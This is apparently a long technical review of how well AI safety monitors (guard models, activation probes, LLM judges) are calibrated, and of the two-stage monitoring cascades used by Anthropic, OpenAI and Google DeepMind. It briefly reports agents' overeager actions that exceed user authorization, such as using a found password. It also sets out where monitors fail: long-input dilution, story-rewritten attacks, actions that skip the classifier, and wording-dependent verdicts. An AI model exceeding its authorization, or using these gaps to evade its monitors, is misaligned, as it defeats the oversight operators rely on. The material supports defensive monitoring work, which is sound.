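In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. Six of the nine were overconfident, and models such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% on AI systems' replies (MD-Judge). On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard again had the lowest ECE, at 34.9%, and the other five models that could judge prompts had ECEs between 40% and 69%.

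The Llama Guard models mostly erred by labeling harmful content safe. On one large set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 labeled 35% of the harmful ones safe and flagged only 4% of the harmless ones.

Calibration also depended on which AI model had written the text. When WildGuard judged replies to jailbreak prompts, its ECE ranged from 9% for one model's replies to 37% for another's. Each model contributed only 33 to 69 replies, so some of that spread is chance, but an operator who switches to a different agent should still recheck the monitor's calibration.

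More recent guards are better, though not uniformly. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict a label directly. It hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the message is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

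If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, s is the log-odds that the message is harmful. On seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.138 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful cases above harmless ones better than any other guard, but it made far more errors at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard.

The improvement over older guards is smaller than that comparison suggests. Llama Guard 3 averaged an ECE of 0.095 on the same seven sets, although its F1 was about seven points lower than LLaDA-Guard's. Liu and colleagues had measured ECEs of 0.161 on prompts and 0.240 on replies for the same model, so an operator shouldn't compare ECE figures from different papers.

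LLaDA-Guard also provides a rare direct measurement of how cutting compute affects a guard's calibration. It normally repeats the scoring with three different sets of hidden words and averages the results. On a validation set, ECE was consistently worse with one pass than with several, and the extra passes helped calibration more than detection. This is probably because a single pass gives a noisy estimate of s, and noise makes some scores more extreme than the evidence justifies.

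### Guards that differ mainly in size

In Lek and colleagues' results, ECE rose with size across three guards, from the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard to the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 to the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. These results don't show that larger guards are less well calibrated, because the three come from different developers who used different training data and definitions of harm. Comparisons within one model family are fairer. The last column below shows results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

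| Family and sizes | Average ECE | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B / 4B / 8B | 0.166 / 0.142 / 0.138 | 80.0 / 82.5 / 82.8 | 32% / 24% / 20% |
| ShieldGemma 2B / 9B / 27B | 0.198 / 0.119 / 0.161 | 35.3 / 74.6 / 35.7 | 2.5% / 10% / 2% |

The smallest Qwen3Guard has about a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest, yet its ECE is only 2.8 points higher. More than half of that difference comes from PHTest, where the smallest model's false alarm rate was 12 points higher and its ECE 11 points higher. This is roughly what we would expect if its extra false alarms had high confidence scores. On another test set, BeaverTails, the smallest model was slightly better calibrated than the largest. ShieldGemma shows no steady trend with size, and its middle-sized model had both the best calibration and the best F1.

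Studies disagree about which of the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 is more accurate. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that the 8-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter version on BeaverTails (72% against 69%). *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 48% for the larger version and 60% for the smaller. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the two had similar F1 scores, but the smaller one flagged 11.5% of harmless prompts and the larger one 4.8%. An operator choosing between two sizes therefore has to test both on their own traffic.

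Pinneri and Louizos also rephrased replies without changing their meaning and checked whether the guard's verdict changed. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, presumably because of the word "unsafe". At least one rephrasing changed the verdict for 0.8% of the replies that the small Llama Guard had confidently called safe, compared with 0.25% for the large one. The small Granite Guardian was also less stable than the large one (0.77% against 0.06%), but ShieldGemma's two sizes were about equal. This test needs no labels, so an operator could use it to look for confident verdicts that depend on wording. Training guards to score rephrasings alike reduced ECE by up to 40%.

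How a guard model is trained can matter far more than its size. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on formats it had not been trained for, such as records of agents' actions and rules written by the operator. It then rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent records, and trained the model to judge every version of a case the same way, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence. On the unfamiliar formats, average ECE fell by 35 points and F1 rose by 45, though the number of parameters stayed the same. Every public guard tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of these formats. An operator who moves a chat guard to agent monitoring should therefore worry about the change of format before the guard's size.

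### Whether smaller judges lower their confidence

Experiments on language models that judge which of two answers is better give a rough estimate of how confidence changes with model size. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) both used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is subtly wrong. The judges stated their confidence as a number. The last column is again an estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding ECE to accuracy.

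| Judges, from larger to smaller | Accuracy | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / mini / nano | 63% / 56% / 27% | 90% / 88% / 84% |
| Llama 70B / 8B | 64% / 55% | 79% / 74% |
| J1-Llama 70B / 8B (trained as judges) | 67% / 55% | 82% / 81% |

Confidence falls with model size in every row, but by less than accuracy does. From GPT-4.1 to mini, accuracy dropped by about 7 points and estimated confidence by 1. The unadjusted monitor in the worked example also lost less confidence than accuracy. A rule that escalates verdicts below 80% confidence would therefore miss many of the extra mistakes. GPT-4.1 nano's row probably exaggerates the gap between confidence and accuracy. Its accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the test gives no credit for unusable or inconsistent answers.

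The pattern doesn't hold for every task or way of measuring confidence. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models' stated confidence was far too high and the largest model's was not, but ECE did not improve steadily with size. On one task, the 13-billion-parameter model's ECE was 240% higher than the largest model's, though both were low, at just under 0.02 and 0.005 respectively.

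A low ECE in a very small model can also lead an operator who chooses a monitor by ECE alone to pick the less accurate one. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), a neural network with 22,000 parameters was right 42% of the time and had an ECE of 0.013, while one with 1.2 million parameters was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.110. The smaller network had low confidence in nearly all its answers, and its average confidence matched its low accuracy.

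### Distillation and quantization

Developers often make small monitors by distillation, training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a large "teacher" model. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that this transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. If the teacher is overconfident, the student learns from overconfident examples.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. The teacher model was right 44.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 74.5%. A student trained on the teacher's answer probabilities was right 26.6% of the time, at 48% confidence. A small classifier trained on the teacher's activations was right 50.3% of the time, at 52% confidence, and a student trained on the classifier's probabilities was right 29.4% of the time, at 35.5% confidence.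 Switching to the classifier's probabilities therefore reduced the student's overconfidence from 21 percentage points to 6, so a developer who distils a guard model can avoid much of the problem by choosing a better source of probabilities.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which makes the model smaller and usually cheaper to run. Rounding the weights changes every logit slightly. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) shows that the verdict changes only if rounding raises the second-placed label's logit, relative to the first's, by more than the gap between them. A shift of 0.3 towards "safe" reverses the verdict if "unsafe" leads by 0.2, but if "unsafe" leads by 4, the same shift only lowers the suspicion score from 0.982 to 0.976.

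Quantization affects close calls most, which are where an operator most needs an accurate confidence score. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which 4-bit versions of models gave less probability to the right answers and had higher calibration error, especially where the original model was already unsure. But *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence changed little. It usually fell slightly at 4 bits, though it dropped 10% for one model on one dataset. An operator who monitors only average confidence could therefore miss the damage to close calls.

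These results come from general language tasks, not moderation. If a guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, few are close enough to 0.5 for a small change to flip the verdict. Small changes could still matter under a strict false-positive limit, because the threshold then sits among many nearly equal scores.

### How activation probes work

An activation probe can cost even less than a small guard. A typical probe takes the thousands of activations for a token, multiplies each one (h) by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the total through the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

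p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)))

The total inside the brackets is the probe's log-odds. To train the probe, developers collect activations from labelled cases and adjust its weights until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This doesn't change the language model, and each probe reading adds only one weighted sum to the computation.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared such probes with separate classifiers that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the main model. The researchers trained all of them on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. At false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the best probes ranked between the 2% and 9% classifiers at catching harmful prompts.

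A probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines its readings. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long text. One of the best probes scored every token, kept a running average that gave half its weight to the newest token, and used the highest value of that average as its score. The other good probe read the activations after an added question about whether the text was harmful, which takes more compute because the main model has to process the question. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the main model, which worked about as well as the 25% classifier and used much less compute.

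These results cover detection, not calibration. One reason not to read the running-average score as a probability is that it depends on how many high-scoring tokens appear in a row. After a harmless opening near zero, one token scoring 0.9 raises the average to 0.45, while three in a row raise it to about 0.79. Longer texts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. The score can rank cases well, but an operator who wants probabilities has to fit them on labelled cases. Cunningham and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the probes and tried to evade them, so the comparison with separate classifiers might differ under attack.

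### Probes that estimate whether a verdict is right

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to estimate the chance that a language model's verdict is right, using the model's activations when it has just judged two answers. They trained each probe on 4,000 of the judge's verdicts to minimise the Brier score, and they used a weighted sum, cut off at 0 and 1, instead of the logistic function. The table compares the probes with the judges' stated confidence. The first row uses questions from the same collection as the training data, and the other rows use new test sets.

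| | Llama 8B, stated / probe | Llama 70B, stated / probe |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, same collection (correctness questions) | 0.174 / 0.075 | 0.131 / 0.025 |
| ECE, JudgeBench (harder) | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.145 / 0.077 |
| ECE, RewardBench (easier) | 0.038 / 0.145 | 0.045 / 0.067 |
| AUROC, JudgeBench (right against wrong) | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

The probes greatly improved calibration on the first two sets but were underconfident on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence when a confident mistake has serious consequences. In a monitoring pipeline, underconfidence would send more correct verdicts to review.

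The JudgeBench results in the last row are more discouraging. The small judge's probe barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The judge was right only 55% of the time, and the probe's average confidence came closer to that figure without identifying which verdicts were mistakes. For the larger judge, the probe ranked verdicts no better than the stated confidence did. An operator could trust such a probe's average confidence, but would gain little by using the probe to choose which cases to escalate.

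The probes' calibration also depended on the training loss. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, a probe trained on the Brier score had an expected calibration error of 0.062 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.218 for one trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. On the easier RewardBench, the Brier-trained probe did worse (0.120 against 0.065). In theory both losses reward accurate probabilities, so details of the training probably explain much of the difference. Operators therefore can't assume that a probe is calibrated just because it was trained with a suitable loss.

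The probes used about 90% less compute than the method they replaced, which runs the judge ten times. But Radharapu and colleagues warn that a probe may need retraining if its judge changes. The same precaution probably applies if the judge's reasoning budget is cut, since their probes read activations from the end of the judge's reasoning, and the judge had been prompted to put any doubts into words.

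### Correcting scores afterwards

An operator can also leave the monitor alone and correct its scores. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value z by a constant T, called the temperature:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.98 (log-odds of 4) becomes 0.88. The operator picks the T whose corrected probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases.

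Applying a single temperature doesn't change how a monitor ranks cases, because it divides every case's log-odds by the same positive number. AUROC therefore stays the same, as does recall at 1% false positives once the operator has adjusted the threshold to match. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, because that threshold corresponds to log-odds of zero, which stay at zero after division. The correction can bring an overconfident monitor's average confidence into line with its accuracy, but it can't restore a lost ability to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

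Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias towards one label without needing labelled cases. The operator gives the guard an empty input, measures its log-odds for "unsafe", and subtracts them from the log-odds of every real case. Llama Guard 3 gave a message containing only a space a 90.5% probability of being safe, which is a log-odds of −2.25 for "unsafe". Subtracting −2.25 adds 2.25 to the log-odds of every case, so a suspicion score of 0.20 becomes 0.70. This keeps the order of the cases but can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

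Liu and colleagues tested both methods. They fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest and used that temperature on all the other datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the guard models.

| Average ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages (6 guards) | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| AI systems' replies (9 guards) | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |

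Neither method reduced ECE much on average. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for users' messages because it improved five of the six guards, but WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, which cancels the gain in the average. WildGuard gave the empty message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction turns even a suspicion score of 0.01 into 0.67. This reduced its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set of mostly harmless ones. Since nearly all live traffic is harmless, an operator should be wary of a correction that does well on a test made up of attacks.

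Temperature scaling worked better when fitted on data from the same source as the test examples. On one set of prompts, a temperature fitted on XSTest left Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) almost unchanged (20.4% against 20.5%), but one fitted on just 100 examples from the same source as the prompts lowered it to 16.4%. On replies from that source, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the same-source temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

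### Why each budget needs its own correction

A temperature fitted at one budget can be wrong at another, even if the cases are the same. In the worked example, scores needed no correction at full budget (T = 1), but after the cut the operator had to halve the scores' log-odds (T = 2). The table shows the results of using each temperature at each budget.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence, T = 1 | Average confidence, T = 2 |
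|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Cut budget | 69% | 80% | 69% |

Keeping the old temperature after the cut leaves the monitor 11 points overconfident. Using the new temperature on cases that still get the full budget makes it about 10 points underconfident. A system that varies its budget from case to case therefore has to record which budget produced each score and apply the matching temperature.

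The same applies to a change of model or precision. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set rules for when a model should answer or abstain, with a 10% limit on the risk of error. It calibrated the rules separately at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and the risk stayed below the limit at all three. The share of questions the models answered varied more with precision. For a monitor, this would mean that recalibration keeps the error rate under control but may send more cases to review.

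These corrections matter most when a rule depends on the size of a score. *SafeRoute* (2025), for example, tests them on the small Llama Guard 3 as a way to decide which cases to pass to a larger guard.

A corrected score also overstates the chance of harm if harm is much rarer in live traffic than in the labelled set. For example, if the operator fits the temperature on a set that is half harmful, but only one live action in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. The operator can correct for this by subtracting 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from every case's log-odds.

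If a cut hurts the monitor more on long cases than on short ones, the operator can fit a separate temperature for each group. This can change the ranking across groups. For example, dividing a long case's log-odds of 3 by a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, which ranks it below a short case whose log-odds stay at 2. But each group needs enough labelled harmful cases, and those are usually the hardest to collect.

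## Two-stage pipelines in deployed systems

In a cascade, the score from the fast first monitor determines whether a slower, better monitor also checks the case. If the fast monitor is wrong and its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, no later stage can correct the mistake.

### What the fast monitor passes on

Operators mostly use one of two rules to decide which cases go to the second stage. A suspicion rule sends every case that scores above a threshold. An uncertainty rule sends cases that score in a middle band and accepts the fast monitor's verdict when the score is close to 0 or 1.

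| Fast monitor's suspicion score | Suspicion rule, threshold 0.1 | Uncertainty rule, band 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Second check | Second check |
| Above 0.9 | Second check | Block |

With these thresholds, both rules miss a harmful case that scores 0.03. They differ only at the top of the scale, where the suspicion rule triggers a second check that can catch false alarms. When harm is rare and few cases score that high, these checks add little work, so a suspicion rule with a low threshold is usually the safer choice. An uncertainty rule makes more sense if the fast monitor's highest scores are very reliable, or if there is no time for a second check on the worst cases.

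Polarized scores are a particular problem for the uncertainty rule because few cases fall in the middle range that it passes on. In the small Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, at least 95% of reasoning chains ended with a label probability above 0.99. A rule that passes on scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore send at most 5% of cases to the slower monitor. Before training, the same models got 18% to 26% of their moderation verdicts wrong, so the slower monitor would never see most of the mistakes.

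A budget cut can also have the opposite effect. If the fast monitor stays well calibrated, its confidence falls and many more cases land in the middle band, as in the earlier worked example. The slow monitor would then have to review those cases, which would use up the money saved on the fast one.

### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a cascade with a suspicion rule handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The fast monitor passes 90% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones to the slow monitor. The slow monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it sees and 1% of the harmless ones. The last column shows what happens if a budget cut means the fast monitor passes on only 70% of the harmful exchanges.

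| | Fast monitor catches 90% | Fast monitor catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges passed on | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless exchanges passed on | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Harmful exchanges caught in the end | 81 | 63 |
| False alarms in the end | about 500 | about 500 |

If the slow monitor read everything at the same error rates, it would catch 90 harmful exchanges and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The cascade catches nine fewer harmful exchanges, with about 95% fewer slow checks and false alarms.

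The figure of 500 false alarms is probably too low. The harmless exchanges that reach the slow monitor are the ones that scored as suspicious on the fast monitor, and many will score as suspicious on the slow one too. The slow monitor may also catch more than 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, because the fast monitor has already missed some of the subtle ones.

After the cut, the slow monitor's workload and the number of false alarms barely change. An operator would see only that the cascade catches 18 fewer harmful exchanges, and could mistake this for a drop in attacks. A better slow monitor can't make up the loss, because only 70 harmful exchanges reach it.

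The operator can lower the fast monitor's threshold to catch the harmful exchanges it now misses, but this may use more compute than the cut saved. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example, the weakened monitor has to pass on about 19% of harmless exchanges to get back to catching 90% of harmful ones. Suppose a fast check originally used 1 unit of compute and a slow check uses 20. The average per exchange was 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 2 units. If the cut halves the compute for the fast check, the new average is 0.5 + 0.19 × 20, or 4.3 units.

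### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a deployed cascade in which both stages use the same model but different reasoning budgets. In the version Anthropic first described, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is told to lean towards blocking and gives a one-token answer, yes to block an action or no to allow it. If the answer is yes, the model judges the action again, this time with written reasoning. Only the final instruction in the prompt changes between stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from its first reading of the prompt.

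| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 of these actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

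Reasoning cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged. More than half of the pipeline's misses came from this slower stage. This doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse at recognizing harm, because the one-token filter was also instructed to be more cautious. But an operator who assumes that the faster stage causes most of the misses could add compute to the wrong stage.

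In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. When Anthropic added both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Pramod and colleagues found large gains from showing a monitor the agent's messages, but their weaker monitors had no access to the agent's actions. Both results suggest that a monitor needs access to those actions. The value of also showing it the agent's explanations may depend on how persuasive they are.

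In August 2026, Anthropic reported a comparison of auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because they were working in a test environment, they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

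Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding routine human approval as a further stage would have helped very little.

The August report also describes attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version missed, but it missed about 2% of the ones the old version caught. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for this test, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases.

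Auto mode has since spread beyond the four plans in the August announcement. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### Actions that skip the classifier

Before the one-token filter runs, fixed rules allow many actions. Claude Code can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without calling the classifier, since users can review and undo those edits with version control. These rules save a lot of compute, but they act as a first stage that allows every matching action as if it were certain to be safe.

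*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous software operations tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because many risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The tasks were much harder than ordinary traffic, and the test came before the August improvements. The result still shows that a pipeline's miss rate can be much higher than its classifier's.

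OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses a fixed rule as its first stage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the user's computer. If an action needs to leave the sandbox, a separate model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort, approves or denies it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven.

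The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and judging what the user wanted, so a smaller reviewer would probably miss more. A sandbox boundary has no score that can drift when an operator cuts time or compute, but the reviewer never sees harm that an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

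Anthropic uses another cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of this safeguard. The jailbreak column counts attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Version | Compute relative to the oldest | Serious jailbreaks / attempts | Production traffic refused |
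|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

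Most of the saving comes from using less compute in the first stage, which processes every exchange. In the third version, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which checks about 10% of traffic. If one check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the average per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. With the probe as the first stage instead, that stage uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

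When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the log-odds from both stages:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

This keeps the information in the probe's score, much as averaging scores with reasoning on and off does. It helps because the two stages make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with an external classifier's.

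Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe so that a low score early in a reply means only that it has detected nothing harmful so far. Suppose a harmful reply and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push that paragraph's score towards 0.5, because half of such replies turn out to be harmful. Their training method gives very little weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmless, so it can stay confident that the paragraph is harmless until something harmful appears. This avoids false alarms during streaming.

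Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's published rate of 0.38%. In the comparison above, however, the oldest version had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the third version had a lower rate than the final one.

The final version also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but this could easily be chance. If the final version were as vulnerable as the third, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious jailbreak about half the time. The result is good evidence that a first stage that uses much less compute didn't cause a large loss of protection, but weak evidence that protection improved.

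### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind tested an uncertainty rule instead. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends everything in between to a Gemini model. The research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

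When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the ordering is uncertain. Beyond some point, deferring more cases raised the error rate, presumably because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

Long inputs were much harder for some probes than for others. The researchers trained the four classifiers below, except Gemini, only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

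| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

As in Anthropic's earlier tests, averaging over the whole text diluted short harmful passages. The standard attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but not enough to solve this problem. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. Taking a maximum can instead cause false alarms, and one probe that did this flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

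The standard attention probe missed about one attack in ten on short prompts but nearly nine in ten on long ones. An operator who tested it only on short prompts would not have discovered the higher miss rate. If the missed attacks in long prompts scored below the lower threshold, which is likely when the signal is so diluted, an uncertainty rule would not send them to Gemini, and the cascade would miss them too.

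Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Attackers could still get past both solutions by disguising their requests. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the sliding-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

### Why these figures don't measure calibration

The headline figures for auto mode, Constitutional Classifiers++ and the Gemini probes do not measure calibration, because they count outcomes at a chosen threshold.

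The word "calibrated" can mislead here, because Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that they chose the threshold at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of a public set of real chats. For the small first-stage classifier in their third version, they chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimized a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses.

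The makers' results therefore can't tell an operator whether a score of 0.03 really corresponds to a 3% chance of harm.

### Deferring by confidence

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and the results affected how they built their cascade. Their probes read Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes mostly understated the stakes, so a score of 0.5 was not the point of greatest uncertainty.

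McKenzie and colleagues ranked the cases by the probe's score and deferred those closest to the median to a slower monitor. They then averaged the two scores for each deferred case. One cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor while running that monitor on only 40% of cases. Deferring cases from the middle worked more consistently than deferring those with the highest or lowest scores.

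How well this method works depends on the mix of cases. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the two groups met. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, the median falls well within the harmless cases, and an operator who defers the cases around it will run second checks on ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the method for deployment, where a probe's purpose would be to flag high-stakes cases for further processing.

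The best probe McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. That is too low for a monitor that blocks users directly. A first stage can have a much higher false positive rate, and they suggest 20% to 40% could be reasonable because the probes catch far more cases at those rates. But the second stage then has to read at least a fifth of all traffic, nearly four times the share that Anthropic's probe passes on.

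### Predicting where reasoning will help

Low confidence is only a rough guide to whether a second check will help. The fast monitor may have low confidence on a case that is too hard for both monitors, and the slow one will still get it wrong. When the fast monitor is confidently wrong about a case that reasoning could solve, the second check never happens because high confidence doesn't trigger it.

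A router tries to predict directly how much reasoning will help. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off as judges of which of two answers was better. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding. It helped little on safety questions and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the judgements worse. When both modes reach the same verdict, reasoning gains the operator nothing, but the operator can't know this without running both.

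Their router reads a numerical summary of the question and the two answers, then chooses a mode before either one runs. It aims for the most correct verdicts within an average compute budget. In its simplest form, this means turning reasoning on when

P(right with reasoning) − P(right without) > λ × extra tokens

Here λ is the penalty per token, which rises as the budget gets tighter. The router matched the accuracy of always reasoning with about half the tokens on cases like those it was trained on.

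The router can also fail when traffic changes. Reasoning used 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on one training set, but only 3.4 times as many on a set of safety cases. A router trained on the safety cases could therefore exceed its budget on cases that needed longer reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving more weight to training cases that required more tokens. This kept the router within its budget but made it somewhat less accurate.

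A monitor's operator would also have to change the training objective to give misses much more weight. Because harm is rare, a router trained on accuracy would learn to use reasoning mainly where it prevents false alarms. The router would need enough labelled harmful cases to learn where reasoning prevents misses.

### Running a cascade on a smaller budget

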